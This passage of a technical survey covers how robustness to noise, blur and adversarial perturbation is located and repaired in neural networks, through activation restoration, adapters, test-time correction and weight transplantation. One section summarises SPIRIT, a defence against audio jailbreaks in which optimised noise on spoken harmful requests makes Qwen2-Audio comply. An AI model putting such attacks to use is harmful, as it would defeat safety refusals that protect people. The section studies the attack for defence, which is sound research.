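| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen2.5) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen2.5) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen2.5) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

The adapters hardly helped anywhere, and they only did the least harm in the last layers. The study leaves out Mistral, where the learning rate was probably too high, and Gemma 2, where no adapter changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

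Labiosa and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call cascade disruption. Restoration supplies the exact clean state for one input, but an adapter changes the processing of every input, and an early adapter alters what all the later layers receive. When they checked this on clean problems, the adapted models diverged from the originals starting at the adapted layers, and the total divergence was largest for the earliest adapters.

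This explanation fits only part of the table. If disruption alone determined the harm, adapters in layers 0 to 4 would have done the most damage, but adapters in the middle layers did more in all three models. Early adapters' divergence totals are also larger partly because they are summed over more subsequent layers.

The study's claim that the layers its diagnostics identify are the most damaging places for an adapter is also too strong. In Phi-3.5, restoration worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered accuracy by about one point, while the worst adapters were in layers 10 to 14. When Labiosa and colleagues retrained the adapters and added layers 10 to 14 in Llama 3, adapters in those layers lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, more than adapters in the early layers where restoration had helped. The results support only the narrower conclusion that a layer where restoration works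 well isn't necessarily a good place for an adapter.

The adapters may also have damaged mathematical ability in general. Adapting every layer lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points, about as much as on perturbed ones, so the corruption drop barely changed. Training on the reference solutions might have caused this damage even without typos. Training adapters the same way on clean problems would help separate the two explanations. On multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer, almost all the effects were close to zero.

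An earlier version of the experiment had given the opposite result. It cut answers off after 100 tokens, often before the model reached its result, and scored the unfinished answers as wrong. One adapter that seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points lowered it by 3.5 points when the models could finish their answers. A repair that changes answer length can therefore appear to improve robustness.

Singh and Krishna tested repairs at the sites they had located in the radar model. They trained linear correctors to predict a neuron's clean activation from the noisy ones, then compared them with a box filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours before the image enters the model.

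| Correction | Recovery on speckled scenes | Correlation lost on clean scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted activations, 38 selective neurons | −3.7% | 0.0006 |
| Predicted activations, 64 restoration neurons | 20.6% | 0.0165 |
| Predicted activations, whole first MLP | 44.4% | 0.0923 |
| First MLP's activations from a filtered copy | 46.9% | 0.0053 |
| Box filter on the input | 47.6% | 0.0094 |

Locating the damage helped to choose which neurons to correct, since correcting the 64 worked far better than correcting the selective ones. But the box filter recovered more than twice as much as the targeted corrector and did less harm to clean scenes. Although the damage passes through the first MLP, the best of these repairs for speckled scenes is applied before the model runs. The filter probably benefits from the simplicity of the scenes, whose edges, stripes and blocks have little fine detail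 for it to destroy.

Real satellite images are a harder test. Restoring the 64 neurons recovered 28.0% of the drop on Sentinel-1 images to which Singh and Krishna added speckle, and 35.0% on Capella images, which they altered by filtering the radar signal instead. Both tests used smoothed versions of the images in place of the unknown ground truth. For land-cover classification, restoring the same neurons had no measurable benefit, and only restoring the whole first MLP clearly helped. The box filter raised the classification score by 8.9 points on speckled images but lowered it by 12.5 points on the original images, so whether it is worth using depends on how many incoming images are badly speckled.

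### Why one correction does not fit every image

A correction can fail even at a site where restoration would undo all the damage. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* examines such failures in InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Ovis2, three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters that answer questions about photographs. Each has an image encoder that turns the photograph into a sequence of visual tokens, which a language model processes along with the question. The test has 765 multiple-choice questions and the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5.

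The restoration experiment measures the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Restoring the output of a single attention or MLP component in the encoder recovered at most about half of the lost margin, except for the last MLP in Ovis2's encoder, which recovered almost all of it. This MLP supplies most of its block's output, so restoring it is nearly the same as restoring the whole stream, which always brings back the clean answer.

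The best component to restore varied between models. In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring the first MLP undid most of the damage from blur. InternVL3 had no comparable site, and restoring some of its early components on their own worsened its performance on blurred images.

The study then tried corrections that could run in deployment. They use no clean version of the image at hand, only the average and spread of activations on clean images in general. Each number in a token's activation becomes

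corrected value = clean average + (clean spread / corrupted spread) × (value − corrupted average)

The correction estimates the corrupted average and spread from the images received so far. The best general version applies the strongest correction to the layers whose statistics have shifted most.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Gain from correction | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
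| InternVL3 2B | 62.5% | 54.4% | 1.0 points | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 65.6% | 53.3% | 1.1 points | 9% |
| Ovis2 4B | 69.4% | 59.0% | 1.6 points | 15% |

Without the weighting between layers, the correction lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models in the prompt that the image might be degraded made no measurable difference.

A more powerful correction didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict each token's clean activation from its corrupted one, using 500 pairs of clean and corrupted images. A deployed system would not have these pairs. On new images, the network recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. It processed each token separately, so a correction that also used the rest of the image might do better.

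The reason lies in how the corruption moves the activations. For each token, the shift is its corrupted activation minus its clean one. The study splits this shift exactly into four parts:

shift = part shared by all tokens + part specific to the position + part specific to the image + remainder

Adding the same vector everywhere can remove only the part of the shift that is shared across images and positions. Adding a separate vector for each position can also remove the part that depends on position. If each image's average shift were known, a correction could also remove the part specific to that image. The remainder varies from token to token within an image.

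Suppose that there are two images with two tokens each, and that the corruption shifts one activation as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | +3 | −3 |
| Image 2 | −3 | +3 |

Every row and column averages zero, so the entire shift is remainder. No correction based on these averages can remove any of it, but restoring the clean tokens would remove all of it. The real shifts were close to this extreme, with the remainder making up most of the total squared shift in every layer the researchers examined, in all three models.

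The shared part was largest for noise and for reduced contrast, where it reached 30% in an early layer. Correction worked well for contrast, with an average gain of 5.7 points, but hardly at all for noise. So although the size of the shared part limits how much of the shift a correction can remove, it doesn't determine how much accuracy the correction restores.

Similar corrections do work for image classifiers, many of which average tokens into a single vector before choosing a class. Averaging cancels much of the token-specific shift and leaves the shared part, which one correction can remove. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise five types of scene from averaged tokens. Corruption lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and correcting the averaged vectors raised it to 84.0%. Applying the same kind of correction to individual tokens at the same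 point in the model recovered between −4% and 4% of the accuracy lost on the multiple-choice questions. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since scene type is easier to recover than the small details that many of the questions depend on.

The damage is spread across many tokens. Under heavy noise, the researchers had to restore about a third of the tokens at the encoder's last block to regain half of the lost accuracy. Choosing tokens by the size or variability of their activations worked no better than choosing them at random. In Qwen2.5-VL, moving every token part of the way towards its own clean value restored accuracy roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Repair at the encoder's output is therefore possible in principle, but it requires information about each token of each image.

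### Patching as a defence

When no clean input is available, researchers can clean up a copy of the perturbed input and use it as the donor for patching. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) used this method to defend language models that take spoken instructions. An attacker adds faint noise to a recording of a harmful request and adjusts the noise until the model complies. On 246 requests, each in three voices, the undefended Qwen2-Audio model responded safely to only 20.5% of the attacked recordings.

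The defence selects neurons by sensitivity, replacing the activations of those that the attack changes most. Patching 5 to 20% of the neurons raised the share of safe responses to between 96.3% and 99.1% in the language model, and to between 99.3% and 99.9% in the audio encoder.

Sensitivity may have worked better here than selectivity did in the radar model because the attacker optimised the noise to change the output. A neuron that changes a lot under such noise is more likely to matter than one that responds to natural speckle. The defence also patches a large share of the network, though it needed fewer neurons to reach high success when it chose the most sensitive ones than when it chose at random.

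The headline safety and usefulness results come from different donors, so they don't describe one complete defence. Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety with activations from the original clean recording, which a deployed system would not have. They measured usefulness on ordinary recordings with activations from a denoised copy. Denoising the recording alone gave 99.2% safe responses, but it lowered an automated usefulness score from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. Patching the language model from a denoised copy kept the score at about 6.8. A defence that is both safe and useful therefore looks feasible, but it would have to achieve both with the same donor.

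The safety measure can also overstate safety, because it looks for set phrases and can count a garbled answer as safe. Another intervention, which added 1 to the most sensitive neurons in the audio encoder, scored 100% on safety even though the model then got 86% of words wrong in a transcription test. The attacks were designed against the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the patching might find noise that still works. The defence takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary response.

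### Does restoration set a ceiling on repair?

Defenders of restoration can reply that it is meant to show how much a repair at a site could achieve, and that finding the repair is a separate problem. If the true clean activation recovers only 10% of the drop, an imperfect estimate of it is unlikely to recover more, and researchers can look elsewhere. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* treats its restoration scores as upper limits on what a repair could recover.

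The radar results fit this view. On the scenes where Singh and Krishna tested their correctors, restoring the clean activations of the 64 neurons recovered 43.8%, while using predicted clean activations recovered 20.6%. For the whole first MLP, restoration recovered 82.1% and prediction recovered 44.4%. In both cases, restoration gave a reasonable upper bound for the learned correction, which recovered about half as much.

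The ceiling applies only to corrections that try to reproduce the clean activation, and Singh and Krishna found a case where a different value worked better. A neuron's activation is a curved function of its input, and a straight-line approximation at the clean input predicts part of the change that speckle causes. When they subtracted only this predicted part throughout the first MLP, leaving the activations near their clean values but not at them, recovery rose from 82.1% to 92.6%. The procedure requires the clean image, so it isn't a practical repair. In the model trained on photographs, it did much worse than full restoration.

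*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that trained edits can make a language model more truthful even when applied to randomly chosen attention heads. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads because a simple classifier could tell true from false answers by their activations. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads had little effect, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to work as well as possible, editing 16 random heads worked about as well as editing the selected ones or adjusting all the attention layers. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were just as effective when edited alone.

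A successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired component carried the damage, and a low restoration score doesn't rule out a trained repair at the same place. Trained edits may not be as flexible against noise and blur as they are for making answers more truthful. Making answers more truthful may require only a general push in one direction, which many heads can supply. Repairing a blurred photograph requires a different change for each token, and a component can make those changes only if it has access to the missing details.

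## Weight transplantation and what it tests

Comparing activations between a robust and a fragile model doesn't show which components' weights account for the robustness. A component's output depends on both its own weights and the outputs of earlier components, so its activations may be cleaner in the robust model only because an earlier layer has removed the noise. Weight transplantation separates these two effects by copying a component's weights from one model to the other while keeping the input the same.

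### What activations leave open

The closest activation experiment is cross-model activation patching, which *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced. The experimenter runs two models on the same input and copies a component's activation from one to the other. The study compared Llama-7B with two fine-tuned versions of it on a task that requires tracking entities in a text. Patching one group of attention heads raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activations along a few directions raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%. Neither result identifies which weight changes caused the improvement, because the copied activations include the effects of earlier fine-tuned layers.

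To see the difference, let g be the computation that a component performs. On the same perturbed input, the component has weights W_F and receives x_F in the fragile model, and has weights W_R and receives x_R in the robust model. The difference between its two activations is then

g(W_R, x_R) − g(W_F, x_F) = [g(W_R, x_F) − g(W_F, x_F)] + [g(W_R, x_R) − g(W_R, x_F)]

The first bracket is the effect of the component's own weights, and the second is the effect passed on from earlier layers. Activation patching copies the sum of the two, while a transplant adds only the first.

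Suppose a component multiplies its input by a single weight. In the fragile model the weight is 2 and the input is 3, so the output is 6. In the robust model both are 1, so the output is 1. Copying the robust model's activation into the fragile model lowers the output by 5. Copying only the weight lowers it by 3, so the other 2 come from the robust model's cleaner input. For the attention head in the first section, whose weights were identical in both models, copying the weights has no effect.

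In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that patching the residual stream can't show whether a component extracts new information or passes on old information. Changing a component's weights instead leaves the incoming stream intact and changes only what the component does with it.

### Transplanting in both directions

The procedure needs two models with the same architecture, preferably trained from the same starting weights:

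1. Measure both models on the same clean and perturbed inputs.
2. Copy one component's weights from the robust model into the fragile one, and leave all other weights alone.
3. Measure the resulting hybrid on clean and perturbed inputs, to see whether robustness appears.
4. Go back to the original models and copy the same component's weights from the fragile model into the robust one.
5. Measure this second hybrid in the same way, to see whether robustness disappears.

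The method is older than its use on single heads and neurons. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls it grafting and writes it as

hybrid weight = recipient weight + mask × (donor weight − recipient weight)

The mask is 1 for the weights to copy and 0 for the rest. The aim was to find a very small set of weights that carries almost all of a fine-tuned skill.

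The table continues the example from the first section, with one layer transplanted in each direction.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Corruption drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Robust | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Fragile with the robust layer | 86% | 66% | 20 points |
| Robust with the fragile layer | 87% | 52% | 35 points |

Transplanting the robust layer into the fragile model cuts that model's accuracy drop from 40 points to 20, recovering 67% of the full 30-point robustness gain. Perturbed accuracy rises by 16 points, or 57% of the 28-point gap.

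The 67% is the share of the difference between the two models' drops in score under perturbation that this layer accounts for. The 57% is the share of the gap between their scores on perturbed inputs that the layer closes. The first figure is higher because the hybrid also scores 4 points lower on clean inputs, which makes its drop smaller. The second figure matters more to someone choosing a model for foggy roads.

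The first figure has the same weakness as the robustness gain, because a model that only guesses can score well on it. A transplant that left the network with 10% accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs would "recover" 133% of the gain, but would score −143% when measured by perturbed accuracy. The table also shows that the hybrid is less accurate on clean inputs than either parent, which suggests that the transplant itself did some damage.

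Transplanting the fragile layer into the robust model raises that model's drop from 10 points to 35, which removes 25 of the 30 points of robustness gain. The 5-point difference between the two directions is an interaction, as with restoration and injection, but here the layer interacts with the other weights rather than with the perturbed signal that bypasses it. Backups and dependencies among the robust layers can again produce an effect in one direction and none in the other.

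Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on facts about invented films, then switched between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights at different token positions as each model read a sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. The reverse transplant, which put pretrained weights back into the fine-tuned model at those two positions, left accuracy close to zero. For some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough by itself, so the other would have looked unimportant if it alone had been reverted.

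The transplanted component can also be a block of layers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model whose programs differ in how often they exceed resource limits and how often they give wrong answers. Swapping the middle 32 layers reproduced nearly all of the difference, and swapping 8 of those layers reproduced part of it. Swapping the first and last quarters of the network had little effect, even though training had changed the weights by similar amounts in almost every layer. The size of a weight change, like the size of an activation change, is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

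### Weight Patching

*Weight Patching*, the 2026 study mentioned in the first section, makes the most detailed use of transplants on single components. It concerns instruction following, not robustness. The recipients are three base Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and the donors are their instruction-tuned counterparts. The prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas.

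Transplanting a component requires deciding which weights belong to it. For an MLP neuron, the study copies the two sets of incoming weights, which determine when and how strongly the neuron activates, and the outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. For an attention head, it copies the query weights, which help determine where the head attends, and the output weights, which help determine what it adds to the residual stream. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many recent models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 24 heads share 8 sets, so copying one set would alter three heads. The test therefore misses anything a head learned through its keys or values.

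The study scores each transplant by an internal signal. It runs the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction and averages the difference between the residual streams at one layer, which gives a direction that represents the instruction. Let S be the similarity between a model's state at that layer and this direction. The restoration score is the average over prompts of

(S with the transplant − S in the base model) / (S in the tuned model − S in the base model)

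If S is 0.1 in the base model, 0.5 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the score is 0.5. Adding the direction to the base model's middle-to-late layers made it follow the instructions much better, so S measures something that affects behaviour. But the study kept only six tasks for which the direction worked well. The score is also an average of ratios, so prompts on which the two models barely differ can distort it.

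A forward pass for every neuron takes far too long, so the study adapts attribution patching to weights. It multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of S with respect to that weight, then adds the results over the component's weights:

effect on S ≈ Σ (tuned weight − base weight) × ∂S/∂weight

Dividing by the same gap as before gives the approximate score. The table compares this score with the score from exact transplants, averaged over the six tasks. The overlap is the share of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons that the two methods have in common.

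| Components and model | Exact | Approximate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 3 billion parameters | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% |
| Heads, 8 billion | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 68% |
| Heads, 13 billion | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% |
| Neurons, 3 billion | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Neurons, 8 billion | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Neurons, 13 billion | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

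The approximation makes the search feasible, but in the two larger models it misses about half of the neurons that exact transplants rank highest. The study ran exact neuron transplants only in a limited set of cases, mainly to compare running times, so its neuron rankings mostly rely on the approximation.

It then compared transplants with cross-model activation patching, using the same scoring. On the capital-letters task, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them highest, while weight transplants ranked neurons in the early layers highest, and the two rankings had little in common. Ablating a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of the performance. Restoring the early neurons that transplants ranked highest recovered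 much more.

The study uses these results to propose a hierarchy in which neurons in early layers form the signal that an instruction applies, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and neurons in late layers turn it into the required text. A component after the layer where S is read can't affect S, so for the late neurons the study instead measures how close the next-token probabilities come to the tuned model's.

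To check that the early neurons supply the middle heads, the study took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and traced which earlier neurons' weight changes best supported each one. It then compared these neurons with those that transplants had found directly:

| Model | Overlap for the best-matching head | Average overlap across 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 8B | 57% | 34% |
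| Llama 13B | 54% | 37% |

This overlap is far more than chance would produce among hundreds of thousands of neurons. But both calculations multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same signal, so some of the overlap results from the method itself.

The study also copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models, which recovered a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions. Components chosen by transplants consistently worked better than those chosen by activation patching, but the comparison favours them because the test itself copies weights. Omitting the key and value weights may also partly explain why the restored heads achieved so little. There is strong evidence that important activations and important weight changes can be in different places, but less support for the claim that heads mainly route the signal while neurons store what training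 added.

For robustness, the definitions of heads and neurons carry over directly, but the score has to cover two inputs instead of one. A suitable score is

(fragile model's drop − hybrid's drop) / robustness gain

For the approximation, accuracy has to give way to a smooth output Y, such as the logit difference. One backward pass on the clean input and one on the perturbed input then give

reduction in drop ≈ Σ (robust weight − fragile weight) × (∂Y_perturbed/∂weight − ∂Y_clean/∂weight)

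with both gradients taken in the fragile model. This is a direct extension of the study's formula, but its accuracy for robustness would need checking against exact transplants, especially if robust training moved the weights a long way.

The hierarchy may not carry over. *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) found that the weights of image networks trained on corrupted images differ from those of standard networks mostly in the early layers, but this measures only the size of the differences. The next section covers experiments that test their effects.

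### Layers that trained together

A transplant can fail because the new layer doesn't suit its neighbours. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found evidence of this in an eight-layer image classifier. They kept the first few layers of a trained network, reset all the later ones to random weights, and trained those again on the same images and task. The new network did as well as the original when they kept only the first one or two layers, but worse when they kept the first four or five. They concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other in ways that retraining the later layers alone could not recover.

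Newer results suggest that single layers are more interchangeable than this implies. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks separately and then averaged their weights. In both an image classifier and a small language model, averaging the whole network caused a large rise in error, but averaging one layer at a time mostly did not. In the image classifier, the rise came from averaging several middle layers together. These results only partly support transplanting single layers, because averaging moves a layer halfway to the other model's weights, while a transplant moves it all the way.

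The control is to transplant the same layer from a second fragile model, which starts from the same weights as the robust model and trains for just as long, but without whatever made the robust model robust. Suppose that this second model scores 90% clean and 50% perturbed, like the first, and that transplanting its layer gives a hybrid with 87% and 49%. The drop is then 38 points instead of 40, so 2 of the 20 points that the robust layer seemed to recover appear without any robust training. That leaves 18 of 30 points, or 60%. The transplant itself also accounts for 3 of the 4 points of lost clean accuracy.

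This subtraction assumes that both donors disrupt the recipient equally. Robust training may move a layer's weights further than ordinary training does, so those distances are worth comparing. Copying a model's own weights back into it is a useful check on the code, because the output must not change, but it does not measure disruption.

### Neurons in a different order

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Swapping two neurons in one layer, along with the next layer's weights for them, leaves the output unchanged. But if only the first layer is then moved to a model with the original order, the next layer applies to each neuron the weights meant for the other. In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020) joined the first part of one independently trained image network to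 the last part of another, and the predictions were random or systematically wrong. They attribute this to differences in what the neurons detect, the scale of their activations, and their order.

The simplest remedy is to train both models from the same starting weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this largely keeps the neurons in the same order, which is why models fine-tuned from the same model combine much better than independently trained ones. *Weight Patching* relies on this, since it pairs each base model with a version tuned from it.

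When two models don't share a starting point, researchers can try to match their neurons before transplanting weights. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) does this for the MLPs of recent language models. It finds the one-to-one pairing of neurons that makes the two models' weights most similar, then reorders one model's incoming and outgoing weights together so that its function stays the same. Matching may not be enough, because reordering is not the only change that preserves a transformer's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes others, including rotations.

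Whether neuron order matters depends on which weights the experimenter transplants. Moving a complete MLP keeps each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, so the order of its neurons has no effect. The MLP still reads from and writes to the residual stream, however, which two independently trained models may arrange differently. A good test of any matching procedure is to transplant between two fragile models that started from different weights. If clean accuracy collapses in that test, a collapse with a robust donor is not evidence about robustness.

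Another approach, stitching, trains a small connecting layer between the parts. That layer can repair a mismatch, but it may also hide real differences. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that how similar robust and fragile networks appear depends on how the layer is trained.

### Normalisation statistics

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each activation x as

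y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, like its other weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and variance σ² are running averages collected during training. After a transplant, the donor weights may produce activations with a different mean and spread, but the next normalisation layer still applies its old averages. If a channel's true mean has moved by two standard deviations, its normalised values are off by about 2 on every image.

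The problem is likely to arise when one parent is adversarially trained. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows that these averages differ between standard and adversarially trained networks, and between clean and attacked images.

The remedy is to recompute the averages for the hybrid, as *Git Re-Basin* (2022) recommends after merging two models. Recomputing them requires no labels and no change to the weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, passes 200 batches of 4,096 training records through the hybrid and averages the results.

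The choice of data for recomputing the averages matters in a transplant, because new averages can themselves make a network more robust. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) corrected the averages of an adversarially trained ImageNet network for corrupted images, which raised the network's accuracy on them from 31.1% to 46.9% without changing its weights. An experimenter who recomputed only the hybrid's averages on foggy images could easily credit the transplanted layer with such a gain. The fair procedure is to recompute the averages on clean training images in the same way for the hybrid, both original models and the twin control.

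This issue does not arise in most language models, because layer normalisation calculates the mean and variance for each token and stores neither. However, the learned scale and shift are specific to each model, so the experimenter has to decide whether to move them with the component. *Beyond Learning* (2026) copies layers between language models without further training, but does not copy the normalisation layers.

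### Attacks made for the old model

Noise and blur don't depend on the model, so every hybrid can receive the same perturbed images. An adversarial attack, however, targets a particular set of weights, and a transplant changes those weights. A hybrid may therefore resist images made to attack the original model only because its weights are different.

How well an attack transfers depends on both the model it was made against and the model it is used on. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made against adversarially trained networks fool other networks more often than attacks made against standard ones, and that they transfer best when the target is also adversarially trained. The same hybrid could therefore look more robust when tested on images made to fool its fragile parent than on images made to fool its robust parent.

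The experimenter therefore has to create new attacks for every hybrid, with the same limit on pixel changes and the same amount of computation as for the parents. Suppose the hybrid in the example scored 66% on images designed to fool the fragile model but only 52% on images designed to fool the hybrid itself. The transplant would then have closed 2 points of the 28-point gap in perturbed accuracy, not 16. A stricter test also includes the attacks made for both parents and counts an image as correct only if the hybrid resists every attack. The experimenter can also run the images designed for the fragile model through the twin hybrid, whose transplanted layer had no robust training, to see how much apparent robustness comes from a mismatched attack.

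## Where weight interventions have located robustness

Researchers have looked for robustness in a network's weights by retraining some of its layers, adding the difference between two models' weights, joining half of one network to half of another, and changing network-wide properties during training. Unlike a strict transplant, most of these methods let some weights adapt to the change. This avoids the damage a new layer can do when it is incompatible with the layers around it, but it can also create robustness in layers where the original robust model had none.

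### Retraining part of a network

The first evidence came from adversarial attacks on small images. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet image classifiers into six consecutive modules. They trained each network on either clean or attacked images. They then reset all the modules before or after a cut-off point to random weights and retrained them on the other kind of image, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10, robustness depended on how the early modules had trained:

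| Fixed modules | Retrained modules | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Late, from clean training | Early, on attacked images | Yes |
| Early, from clean training | Late, on attacked images | No |
| Late, from adversarial training | Early, on clean images | No |
| Early, from adversarial training | Late, on clean images | Yes |

Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the loss. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off one layer at a time in ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the benefit levelled off after about seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules, and none made up for a lack of adversarial training in the early modules.

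On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered too. This shift is hard to interpret because the ImageNet experiment used a single architecture, a tighter limit on pixel changes and a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. But Siddiqui and Breuel saw a milder shift in the same direction when they kept the CIFAR-10 training settings and used Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes at full size. Image size is therefore probably part of the reason.

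Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove that a robust early part can be enough. They call the first j layers semirobust if some function G of their output still tracks the right label under the worst allowed perturbation. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the condition is

average over inputs of [minimum over perturbations of label × G(output of layer j)] ≥ γ

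Their theorem states that the later layers are also semirobust if each one depends strongly enough on the layer before it and tracks the label better than that layer, by a set margin, under every allowed perturbation. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since a layer that outperforms a robust layer under every attack is itself robust. Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining experiments are better evidence that robustness in early layers carries through to later ones.

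Another measure from the same period points to a different part of the network. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, took networks that were already robust and asked how much harm a small change to one layer's weights could do. They define the module robust criticality of layer i as

MRC(i) = max R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ), where ‖Δθᵢ‖ ≤ ε‖θᵢ‖

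Here θ is all the network's weights, Δθᵢ is a change to layer i alone, and R is the loss under attack. They set ε to 0.1, so the change can be up to a tenth as large as the layer's weights. To save computation, they created the attacked images once, using the original weights, and searched for the weight change that most increased the loss on those images. Because the attacks don't adapt to the new weights, the result can understate how much a weight change could increase the loss under attack.

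In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was in the second of four stages. Training only that layer further on clean images improved clean accuracy and preserved robustness. Doing the same with a critical layer in the last stage gave the worst trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

This can be true even if early layers are the ones that need adversarial training. A late layer may be critical because every robust feature passes through it, although ordinary training could have produced an equally good layer. MRC also counts only the loss under attack, so a weight change that ruins performance on clean and attacked inputs alike gets a high score. Subtracting the rise in clean loss would give a measure closer to the corruption drop.

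### Shallow layers that lose their robustness

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied natural corruptions instead of attacks. They argue that shallow layers become robust early in ordinary training, then lose that robustness as they fit clean images. During training, the shallow layers' features for clean and corrupted versions of an image became less similar, while deeper layers showed no steady decline in similarity.

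Two interventions on the weights of ResNet-50's shallow layers improved its accuracy on ImageNet-C, which was 39.2% without either intervention. Freezing these layers early in training while the others kept training raised accuracy to 42.5%. Weight reversion, which resets the shallow layers to a saved early state partway through training and then trains them at a much lower learning rate, raised it to 43.1%.

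Their timing tests support only half of the explanation. Using a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes, they froze the shallow layers at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Freezing at any of these points beat ordinary training, though later freezing worked slightly less well. Reverting to the weights from epoch 0 also beat ordinary training. At epoch 0 the shallow weights are still random, so no robustness can have emerged yet. The results support the claim that training on clean images makes shallow layers more fragile, but they don't show that these layers first have to learn something robust.

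Siddiqui and Breuel had earlier found that resetting the early layers of an ordinary network, without retraining, tended to make it more robust to attacks, though it usually reduced clean accuracy a lot. Weight reversion also reduces clean accuracy, but by less. When Yang and colleagues combined it with five existing training methods, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 1.9 to 2.5 points, which partly explains why those networks lost less accuracy when images were corrupted.

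### Adding a weight difference

*Robust Weight Signatures*, the 2023 study that found the largest weight differences in early layers, also tested what those differences do. Its procedure trains a standard network and a network for one type of corruption from the same pretrained weights, θ_init. It then calculates how far each has moved:

v_std = θ_std − θ_init

v_c = θ_c − θ_init

signature = v_c − (projection of v_c onto v_std)

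patched weights = θ_std + α × signature

The projection is the part of v_c that points in the same direction as v_std, and α sets the strength of the patch. Suppose standard training moves a network's two weights by (4, 0), and training on foggy images moves them by (3, 2). The projection is (3, 0), so the signature is (0, 2), and the patched network has moved by (4, 2). A full transplant would give (3, 2).

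The method assumes that a network stores its fit to clean images and its robustness in nearly perpendicular directions. If the fog-trained network is robust partly because it moved by 3 instead of 4 in the clean-image direction, the signature does not capture that part of its robustness.

The table shows average accuracy over 19 corruptions at severity 5, with a separate signature for each corruption. The last column gives the accuracy of the networks trained on each corruption.

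| Network and dataset | Standard | Signature in first five layers | Signature in all layers | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.4% | 84.9% | 75.4% | 89.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 64.7% |
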